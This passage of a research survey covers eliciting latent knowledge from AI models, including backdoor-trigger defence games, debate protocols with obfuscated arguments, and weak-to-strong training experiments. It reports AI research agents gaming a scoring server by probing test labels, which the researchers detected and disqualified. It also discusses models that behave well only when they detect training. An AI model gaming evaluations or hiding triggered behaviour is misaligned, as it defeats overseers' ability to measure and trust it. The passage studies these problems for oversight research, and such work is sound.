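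A faithful copy of a network's answers includes the wrong ones, so distilling a human simulator produces a simpler human simulator. The explicit tree might help elicitation, because its intermediate steps could include facts that the network's answers leave out. But the algorithm finds those steps only if they are already linear functions of the features.

### Explanations for unlikely properties

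The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain the behaviour of whole networks and doesn't expect their features to always be linear. It bases its hope of doing this on a principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, gives a formal version that grew out of a question Paul Christiano asked.

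The formal version concerns reversible circuits, which are built from logic gates and never send two inputs to the same output. Each circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier, which receives a circuit and an advice string, such that

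- for every circuit with property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes the verifier accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string does.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of all strings, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. There would be about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of getting none would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with property P therefore presumably has some special structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones, and the advice string could contain that explanation.

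The verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as they are rare among random circuits. Requiring it to reject every circuit that lacks the property would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson doubts even the weaker statement. He describes a version in which the circuit is a neural network with n outputs, and the unlikely property is that each of the 2^(2n) inputs makes at least one output positive. He suspects that a network with this property would typically have it for an obscure reason that has no short explanation.

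There is little evidence either way. Neyman reports that small circuits with property P, generated by a method a reader suggested, had obvious structure, but small circuits have little room for structure that isn't obvious. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a weakened version of the conjecture would imply arbitrarily stronger versions.

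Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that a good advice string exists. Finding one could still be infeasible, as finding the members of a planted clique seems to be.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted such explanations partly for mechanistic anomaly detection, which is noticing when a model produces a familiar output in an unfamiliar way. In the vault example, the predictor might forecast a picture of a diamond because the diamond is there, or because someone has tampered with the camera. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers the possibility that two such mechanisms are quite different but intractable to tell apart, and discusses four ways to deal with tampering in that case. In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than is possible by random sampling, as described in its *Competing with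 sampling*.

### Recognising a hidden trigger

A model could behave well on almost every input and differently on a rare trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use a game to study when a defender with the model's full description can recognise the trigger as it arrives:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function from a known class.
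2. A random draw from the distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, which differs from the first on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the first function with a random input, or the second with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random draw in step 2 is essential because an attacker who could choose both functions after seeing the trigger could sometimes make the two cases look identical.

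With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/V. Here V is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender runs the suspect function on a sample of about 1/(5ε) random inputs and learns a new function from the answers. At least 80% of such samples contain none of the altered inputs, so the new function usually behaves like the original. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the input it received, and raises the alarm if the suspect function disagrees with the vote.

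Halfspaces on 1,000 features have a VC dimension of 1,001. If the attacker changes one input in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and the defender is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time.

The same method runs in polynomial time for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from correct labels, so efficient learnability implies efficient defendability. The converse is false, at least in a model of computation where every function has access to a shared random table. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. The class is still efficiently defendable, because any two of its functions differ on about half of all inputs and an attacker therefore can't find a second function close enough to the first.

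Decision trees are a less artificial case in which defence is faster than learning. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches. Suppose the trees have 1,000 leaves and the defender flags any input that reaches a leaf 20 or more levels down. Less than 0.1% of random inputs do so. But if the original tree and the attacker's tree disagree on the trigger and on fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰, the trigger must reach a leaf at least that deep in one of them. That tree is almost certainly the attacker's, because the attacker chose the original before the trigger was drawn.

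Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the richer class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, because cryptography can hide a behaviour from every efficient inspection. A defender with unlimited time would still win, because the VC dimension of that class is only polynomial. A statistical-computational gap can therefore remain even when the extractor has a complete description of the model.

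*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) studies how to remove a trigger without detecting it, when defenders can query the suspect model while building a clean one. An older theorem by Feldman implies that such queries offer no real advantage over learning from random samples if the method must work for every input distribution and the labels may be arbitrarily wrong. The paper therefore concentrates on particular well-behaved distributions.

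Christiano and colleagues study triggers as an analogy for a model that cooperates only when it detects signs of being in training. They find learning-based defences unsatisfying for that case, because a similar learning process would have produced the behaviour. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how the model computes its answer, as the leaf-depth test does. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* agenda lists as unsolved the problem of finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

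### What a record of training would add

Christiano and colleagues use an example to prove that defence can fail. In that example, the trigger would be easy to detect with one piece of information from the function's construction. For a trained model, the equivalent is a record of its training. Neyman has asked whether a short summary of that record would be just as useful, a problem that Aaronson describes.

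Let x be the training data and all the random choices made during training, and let f(x) be the trained model, where f is computable in polynomial time. x might have n² bits and f(x) might have n. Some properties depend only on f(x) but may be efficient to compute only with x as well. Neyman asks whether there is always an efficiently computable digest of x, with length proportional to n, that makes the same properties efficient to compute.

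Aaronson's candidate counterexample uses modular exponentiation. Let N be the product of two secret n-bit primes, p and q, and let b be a number whose powers modulo N take as long as possible to repeat. The "trained model" is

f(x) = bˣ mod N

and its properties are the values of cˣ mod N for other numbers c that share no factor with N. Repeated squaring computes any of these quickly from x. The model f(x) also determines them all, but nobody knows an efficient way to get them from f(x) alone.

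Powers modulo N repeat every (p − 1)(q − 1) steps, so the remainder of x after division by that number is a sufficient short digest. If N is 77, or 7 × 11, the powers repeat every 60 steps, and an exponent of 1,234,567 has the same effect as an exponent of 7. If p and q are 1,000-bit primes and x has a million bits, the remainder has about 2,000 bits. But anyone who knew (p − 1)(q − 1) could factor N, and nobody knows how to compute this remainder, or any other digest that would work, without factoring N. The example would fail against a quantum computer, which could factor N, and its f is very different from an ordinary training procedure. If the example holds up, though, it rules out a general guarantee that a short digest can replace the full record.

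### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An extractor can also question the model and have a second AI look for mistakes in its answers. In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One debater breaks its claim into simpler claims, the other disputes one of them, and they continue until the judge can check the disputed claim directly. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

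Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges in *Debate update* (2020) and found that it can fail when the debaters' computing power is limited. A dishonest debater can present an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a few false steps that neither debater can locate. Both know the conclusion is false, but the honest debater can't say which step to reject.

The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater argues that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X, then splits each range the same way. An honest debater who knew which half to dispute every time could factor the number. A debater who guesses would have to choose correctly about 1,024 times in a row to reach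 the smaller factor, a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and honest arguments looked much the same. The honest arguments they wrote out for comparison were still far from complete at 20 to 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to favour the honest side.

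The problem matters for elicitation because Barnes and Christiano wanted to learn anything that a model knows. A model may reach an answer through concepts it has learned from data, while an argument that a person can follow may have a completely different structure. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that the argument people can judge may be too long for the model to write, even when the model's own computation is short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate between limited debaters can establish only what those debaters could verify anyway. For that, the argument has to be small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it.

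### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, remove the need to locate the flaw. One AI, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover claims that this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into q subclaims.
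3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. The prover gains if these imply a different probability for the original question in the direction it named, and loses if they move the other way.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. After d rounds, a person judges the last claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimator was and in which direction.

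The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can reject the conclusion while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim that is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error falls to about one point, so the prover gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

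But an honest prover can also lose if its argument is too sensitive to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown into subclaims ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. Without this limit, a dishonest estimator could hide a large error in the conclusion among tiny errors in the subclaims.

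For example, suppose a drug is effective if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 must be wrong to overturn the majority. In the most damaging pattern of errors, a random 17 of the 66 are always wrong, so the conclusion always changes even though each study is wrong only about a quarter of the time. Here ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies support the drug, a single error among them is enough, and ρ is 50. If a conclusion needs every one of 99 subclaims to be true, as in a step-by-step proof, ρ is 99.

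An honest prover with a stable argument, whose subclaims it can all answer, earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For any prover, some estimator can limit the average reward to at most that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small excess η. Training therefore favours correct answers, and the difference shows after about ρ^d debates. With five rounds and 99 subclaims each, this takes about 1,000 debates at ρ = 4, while checking every branch would involve about 10 billion claims.

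The estimator, however, can be enormous. The theorem bounds its size by an amount of order

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where n is the length of the question in bits. To guarantee that the prover is right on 90% of questions, η has to be about 0.02/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4, five rounds, ten subclaims per round and 1,000-bit questions, the bound is about 10²⁵, ignoring constants. With 99 subclaims, as in the drug example, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10⁸⁹. The bound counts as efficient only because the theorem treats q as a fixed small number.

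The theorem proves that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't give an efficient way to find one. The proof starts with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers. Whenever the prover's strategy can be used to distinguish the estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts them to remove the difference. This has to stop after a limited number of adjustments, but each one uses the true answers, which nobody can compute in a reasonable time. In practice, training would have to find an estimator.

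The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the definition above.

### A simpler protocol and its limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with random checks. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent can either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case the prover loses, or pick a subclaim at random to examine further.

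In the drug example, a prover who falsely says that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so an opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim. For arguments with other structures, a linear program gives the best probabilities for choosing each subclaim, and the chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ. If ρ is 4, the chance of following false claims through five rounds to one that the judge can reject is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 7,000 repetitions catch a dishonest prover 99.9% of the time.

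This protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate but works on every individual question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had believed that only an average guarantee was possible. Honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. The opponent's strategy is explicit, so finding an estimator is no longer a problem.

The dependence on ρ remains. Li and colleagues prove that if the best available breakdown has sensitivity ρ at every step, any protocol that uses only human judgements, and no information about how people make them, needs on the order of ρ^d judgements to find a flaw reliably. For an argument in which every step must hold, such a protocol does no better than a full search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AI systems could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, leaving debate for claims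 that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Some related protocols need only one AI. According to Li and colleagues, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives efficient proofs for computations that tolerate errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, or whose judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tested a related method on image classification and found that the prover did about 60 times as much work as evaluating the answer directly would take. The test used a simple majority vote, which the verifier could have estimated by sampling, without a prover.

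### Problems that AISI lists as open

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda includes proving the no-coincidence conjecture among its open problems, along with many questions about debate. It predates the correction to the stability definition and the protocol of Li and colleagues, but most of the questions still apply:

- Can anyone reduce the estimator's size, or prove that it has to be so large? UK AISI expects that constructing the estimator takes exponential time in general, and asks for a proof, a counterexample or natural assumptions that would make it faster.
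- Can a general method turn unstable arguments into stable ones, as error correction does for computations? Most real arguments have at least one delicate step, such as the initial interpretation of the question.
- How can a judge tell whether several pieces of evidence are independent? An argument that cites 66 studies is much less stable if they all rely on the same flawed dataset.
- Can a protocol prevent the prover from steering the debate towards questions that people consistently get wrong? The theorems take human judgement as the truth, so they offer no protection against such errors.
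- Is there a useful definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness? It might allow a debate to reveal a model's best guess when the model doesn't know the answer.
- How can training prevent a debater from withholding its best arguments so that training never reinforces them?

UK AISI's alignment team also wants to find out by experiment whether small changes to subclaims often overturn conclusions in practice, and whether obfuscated arguments arise in debates between AI systems as they did in debates between people.

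## Experiments on language models

Language models and their supervisors rarely satisfy a theorem's assumptions exactly, so only experiments can show how fully weak labels recover a strong model's ability in practice. In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran many such experiments on models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million.

### How much of the gap weak labels close

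One of their experiments used image classifiers, and its numbers show how to compute the performance gap recovered (PGR). The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an older classifier that identified 56.6% of images correctly. A linear classifier on a stronger model's features reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. The weak labels therefore closed 7.6 points of an 18.3-point gap:

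PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) ÷ (74.9 − 56.6) = 0.42

The stronger model's pretraining had used no classification labels. The result is therefore relevant to one of the doubts Burns and colleagues raised about their language experiments, which was that the models had already read a lot of human text about the tasks.

The language experiments covered three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 standard benchmarks, converted to yes-or-no questions about topics such as ethics and common sense. The second was predicting the best move in a chess puzzle. The third was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer.

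| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Change that helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | a confidence term in the loss |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some pairs of similar size | training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | first training the student to predict the text of the replies |

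The confidence term had the largest effect. It trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's current answer, rounded to yes or no. The weight on the student's answer eventually rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the student leans towards "no", the target is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training reinforces the student's disagreement. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

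The weak labels were the same in both cases, and the extra term requires very little additional computation. Therefore, neither a lack of labels nor the need for a long search caused about three quarters of the original shortfall. The term added the assumption that the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with the weak labels. The assumption doesn't always hold. On some benchmarks the term made little difference or reduced accuracy, particularly when the two models were close in size.

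For the largest models, prompting with five correctly answered examples often worked about as well as training. The knowledge these benchmarks test may therefore have been easy to extract anyway.

### Students that fit the labels too well

A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than that, and often noticeably more, which means they repeated some of their supervisors' errors. This helps explain why ordinary training doesn't recover all of the strong model's knowledge.

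Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student gives the same answer on 80%. The student disagrees with the supervisor on only 20% of questions, so it can't have corrected all of the supervisor's errors and must be wrong on at least 10% of questions. It also matches the weak labels more often than the true answers do (80% against 70%), so a more thorough search for the best fit to those labels would make this student worse.

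When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every training example once. On the language benchmarks, stopping at peak accuracy would have added about 0.15 to the performance gap recovered (PGR), but finding that peak requires true labels. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gained only about a third as much.

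According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Busbridge and colleagues found in 2025 that adding more examples labelled by the teacher eventually eliminates the student's advantage, even when the student is much larger than the teacher. More examples would have helped if a shortage of data had been limiting the student.

Burns and colleagues directly tested how the kind of error a supervisor makes affects its student. They trained linear classifiers on a model's features for science questions, and compared two supervisors with the same accuracy. The student could reproduce the mistakes of one supervisor, which used a subset of the student's features, and hardly improved on it. The other supervisor made random mistakes, and the student became much more accurate than it.

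A more extreme test added the supervisor's answer to every question, in a sentence beginning "I think this is", so the student only had to copy a word. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. The labels hadn't changed, and the questions contained no less information about the truth. This is a failure of identifiability, because copying now fitted the labels perfectly and was easy to learn.

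In the unmodified experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of other pretrained models, at least with limited data. They don't expect models to have the same trouble fitting the errors of human supervisors.

Their experiments also bear on the theorems that assume the truth is a linear function of fixed features. On a subset of the benchmarks, a linear classifier trained with true labels on the model's final features averaged 72% accuracy, while training the whole model on true labels gave 82%, so the truth was not completely linear in those features. After the whole model was trained on weak labels, a new linear classifier trained with true labels reached 78%. Ordinary training on partly wrong labels had made the truth easier to extract with a linear classifier,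 even though the model's own answers were less than 78% accurate.

### Choosing which weak labels to trust

A supervisor's labels become much more useful if someone can tell which of them are right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a weak model's label is right from the model's internal state at the end of its answer. They trained the network on multiple-choice questions with known answers, then used it to select weak labels on five other multiple-choice datasets.

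With a supervisor that was right 52.6% of the time, about 98% of the selected labels were correct. Selecting them took little computation, because the weak model had already computed its internal state while answering.

Their measure of success, recovery, starts from the untrained student's accuracy, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's. The difference is large in one of their experiments, where a 1-billion-parameter model with 43.1% accuracy supervised a 13-billion-parameter model.

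| Student's training | Accuracy | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0 | 0.81 |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Selected weak labels | 80.9% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| True labels | 81.2% | 1 | 1 |

The untrained student already has a PGR of 0.81, so a high PGR doesn't always mean that the supervision helped much. Recovery shows more clearly that random weak labels helped little here, while selected ones helped almost as much as true labels.

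Across eight pairs of models answering multiple-choice questions, recovery ranged from 0.93 to 1.14 with selected labels and from 0.12 to 0.91 with random ones. On competition mathematics, recovery with selected labels was about 0.9, even when the supervisor solved fewer than 5% of the test problems.

The original shortfall in these experiments came mainly from not knowing which labels to trust, and the true answers to related questions provided that information. Selecting labels this way became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also depends on the supervisor's mistakes being detectable from its internal state, and a misconception held with full confidence might not be.

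PGRs above 1 show that training on true labels isn't always an upper limit. In chess, a student with 14 billion parameters solved 44.1% of test puzzles after training on selected weak labels and 39.9% after training on the same number of randomly chosen puzzles with true labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues then replaced the weak labels on the selected puzzles with true ones, which changed about 5% of the labels. The student trained on these solved 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. A PGR of 1 may therefore mean only that weak training has matched training that used true labels poorly.

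### A search by nine AI agents

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran a much larger search over training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The models' task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer.

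Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours, and the computing and model access cost about $18,000.

The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared results. One method with a PGR of 0.93 worked as follows:

1. Find a direction in the strong model's features along which each comparison and its reverse get opposite answers. This step uses no labels, so the weak labels decide which end of the direction means "better".
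2. Build a training set mostly from examples where that direction and the weak label agree, and train the student on it briefly.
3. Try small random changes to the student's weights, and move in the directions that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the two replies swap places.
4. Repeat with 16 random starting points and combine the results.

Most of the information in this method comes from the strong model. The weak labels help choose among the patterns already present in that model's features.

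The weak labels and the pair of models stayed the same throughout, so the information in them did not limit the result to the researchers' 0.23. Once someone has found the right method, running it is also quick, since each training run on these small models took less than two hours.

But the agents' search also drew information from the test set. They couldn't see its true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned the PGR. Choosing the best of 1,000 methods fixed in advance would draw only about 10 bits of information from the test labels. Adaptive submissions, in which each can depend on earlier scores, can reveal far more. Some agents changed their answer to one test question, checked whether the score rose, and so learned the correct label. Others tried many random starting points and built on whichever scored best. Anthropic's *Automated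 Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up.

Even a few bits of information from the test set can resolve a failure of identifiability. If two methods fit the weak labels equally well and only one finds the truth, a single comparison on the test set shows which to use. A supervisor with no true labels could run the same 800 hours of experiments but couldn't recognize the best result. The improvement from 0.23 to 0.97 therefore doesn't demonstrate a statistical-computational gap, because the search used information from the test set in addition to the weak labels and computing time.

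Tests on other tasks show how much the improvement depended on the original dataset. Anthropic reports that the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 at judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 at judging computer code. The second method tested achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, that method relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code. They allowed only the methods' numerical settings to be tuned for the new tasks.

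A production-scale trial of one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 was less successful. On a dataset about the helpfulness of chat replies, the method improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but according to the research post, it had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. The method estimates how the supervisor's error rate varies between examples, then combines each weak label with the strong model's own preference between the replies. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

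Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences badly, because they only compared the probabilities of two one-word answers, A and B. Letting the model reason first might have produced a clearer signal. If so, the model had the information and the method failed to extract it, but the trial can't rule out that the model lacked it.

### Facts that sampling does not reach

Weak-to-strong experiments test whether training improves answers. Another way to look for latent knowledge is to compare what can be read from a model's internal state with what the model produces. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who a person married or which company made a product.

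The measure of a model's knowledge of a fact was the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a scoring method ranked the correct one higher. If the only correct answer scores higher than three of four incorrect ones, the result is 0.75. External scoring used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would call a proposed answer true. Internal scoring used a linear classifier on the model's hidden features, trained on about 2,000 other questions with known answers.

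In all three models tested, internal scoring ranked answers better than any external method. The relative difference averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The classifier is easy to train, so reading this knowledge from the features took neither a difficult search nor an unusual amount of data. Training did require true labels, though for facts other than the ones tested.

Getting the model to produce the answer was harder. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and all 1,000 were wrong for 56% of questions. They then added the correct answer to the list. On 9% of all questions, internal scoring ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 samples.

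A result of 0 out of 1,000 suggests a probability below about 0.3% per sample, and possibly far below. Choosing the sample with the highest internal score improved accuracy by 12% relative to the model's usual answers. Accuracy could have improved by a further 40% if the correct answers had been among the samples.

This shortfall comes from the kind of search that Huang and colleagues analysed with their coverage coefficient. A different search, such as scoring candidates from an outside list, might avoid it. For a question about someone's spouse, the list could include all 8.2 billion people, and scoring them at 1,000 per second would take about 95 days. A shorter list of plausible names would take much less time.

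But the classifier would then have to be far more accurate than the experiment showed. It ranked the correct answer above the wrong answers the model had sampled, perhaps a few hundred names or fewer. If it ranked just one in a million of the other names above the real spouse, that would be about 8,200 people. If the classifier isn't accurate enough, a longer search only finds more false answers.

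A later result makes it less clear what such classifiers detect. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested how well different signals predict whether a model will fail on a question. It measured the chance that a signal scores a question the model fails higher than one it gets right, which is 0.5 for guessing. Asking the model for its confidence gave 0.50 to 0.59, and a classifier on its hidden features gave 0.58 to 0.72. The average failure rate of five other models on the same question predicted failure best, at 0.86 to 0.93.

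The classifier's success may therefore reflect which questions are hard for every model, so it is weak evidence that a model has knowledge of its own limits. This objection applies less to *Inside-Out*, because its measure compares answers to one question at a time and the question's difficulty affects them all. Its classifier could still be detecting how plausible an answer sounds in general. A classifier trained on another model's features and applied to the same answers would help separate the two explanations.

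### Looking for truth without any labels

If a model represents truth in a distinctive way, a search might find that representation without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, writes each question in two versions, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". It then trains a linear classifier on the model's features to give the two versions confident and opposite scores. A classifier that detects truth gives such scores because exactly one of the two answers is right.

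With 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label one version of each true and the other false, and the CCS training loss is the same for all of them, including the correct one. A linear classifier can express only some of these labelings, but they may include "agrees with the person mentioned in the prompt". Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that this happens. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) says that CCS could find a classifier for a character's opinion, or for the presence of irrelevant words, instead of one for correctness.

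Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They picked one of the two solutions at random and made it stand out, so the added feature was useless for finding the correct one. Adding a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with the chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

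The effect was stronger on political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its factual correctness. These methods included classifiers trained with true labels on an easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger.

These are failures of identifiability, and a few suitable labels could fix them. In the mathematics test, a classifier that followed the character's opinion would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching 20 true labels. But for the questions that matter most in elicitation, nobody can supply even 20 labels on which truth and the competing feature differ.

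Another of their tests was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that relied on them scored above 0.75, on the same scale where guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers trained instead on the easier number task reached 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion. A larger training set might help if 1% of its examples were malicious, but probably not if all of them were safe.

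A third test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. Every method's scores were nearly as confident for the opinions as for the mathematics. More data or computing can't recover an answer that doesn't exist, so a high confidence score is poor evidence that a method has found a correct answer.

In 2025, Wen and colleagues searched for labels with a different method, internal coherence maximization. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible sets for 1,000 statements, so this search could be computationally hard.

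The method nevertheless performed well. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on its labels was competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions, mathematics problems and the helpfulness of replies. In a larger test, the method replaced human labels in training a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. A production reward model rated this version about as highly on average as one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code.

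The extensive search was mostly unnecessary on these datasets, because good labels were easy to find. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, compares the method with simpler ones. In one of these, the model labels some examples and then relabels them several times, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. Canavan and colleagues report that this gives labels of similar accuracy with much less computation.

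But labels can be coherent without being true. If someone labelled every statement according to one party's opinions, each label would help to predict the rest. The simpler method had this problem in the test on political statements, where it too labelled them by political leaning when prompted for factual correctness. Running it for longer would not obviously help, because nothing in the procedure selects for truth over another pattern that the model can predict more easily.

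Researchers can study such mix-ups more directly when they know both the true answer and the competing one. In 2024, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to answer falsely in some contexts. A classifier can then be trained only on contexts where the model answers truthfully and tested on the others. If it matches the model's false answers there, the training examples did not distinguish the truth from the model's output, and more examples from truthful contexts would not fix this.

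### An experiment to separate the causes

These results suggest how to tell the three kinds of failure apart in a single experiment. It needs a task with known answers, which the researchers hide from the training process:

1. Train the strong model on different numbers of weak labels, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.
2. For each number, repeat the training with several computing budgets. The budget pays for longer training, more starting points and a wider choice of methods. A score that uses only weak labels and unlabelled examples has to make every choice.
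3. Repeat both steps with true labels, and again with true labels after randomly flipping enough of them to match the weak supervisor's accuracy.
4. Compute the score from step 2 for the best model trained on true labels.

The last step takes little compute and is the most informative, because it shows whether the search in step 2 would have chosen the right model if it had come across it.

| Score of the model trained on true labels | Likely cause of the shortfall |
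|---|---|
| No better than the weakly trained model's, however many weak labels there are | Identifiability |
| Worse on a small set of weak labels but better on a large one | Too little data |
| Better even on the labels used for training | Search |

For example, suppose a weak supervisor is right on 80% of 10,000 questions. A weakly trained student agrees with 88% of the supervisor's labels, and a student trained on true labels agrees with 81%. If the score is agreement with the supervisor's labels, training has already found a model that scores higher than the one trained on true labels, so a larger computing budget can't help. If the weakly trained student agreed with only 70%, training would have missed a better-scoring model, and more computing might find it.

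The randomly flipped labels in step 3 are used to test how much the pattern of the supervisor's errors matters. If the student does well with them and badly with the weak labels, the number of wrong labels can't explain the difference. Burns and colleagues found this difference in experiments on linear classifiers.

True labels provide a fair comparison only if training can use them well. If a model's features encoded an answer as the parity of many bits, ordinary training might fail with true labels as well as weak ones. Both students would then be near chance, and PGR would not measure the knowledge they had missed. To rule this out, researchers could plant the knowledge in a model themselves, so that they would know what a successful extraction should find.

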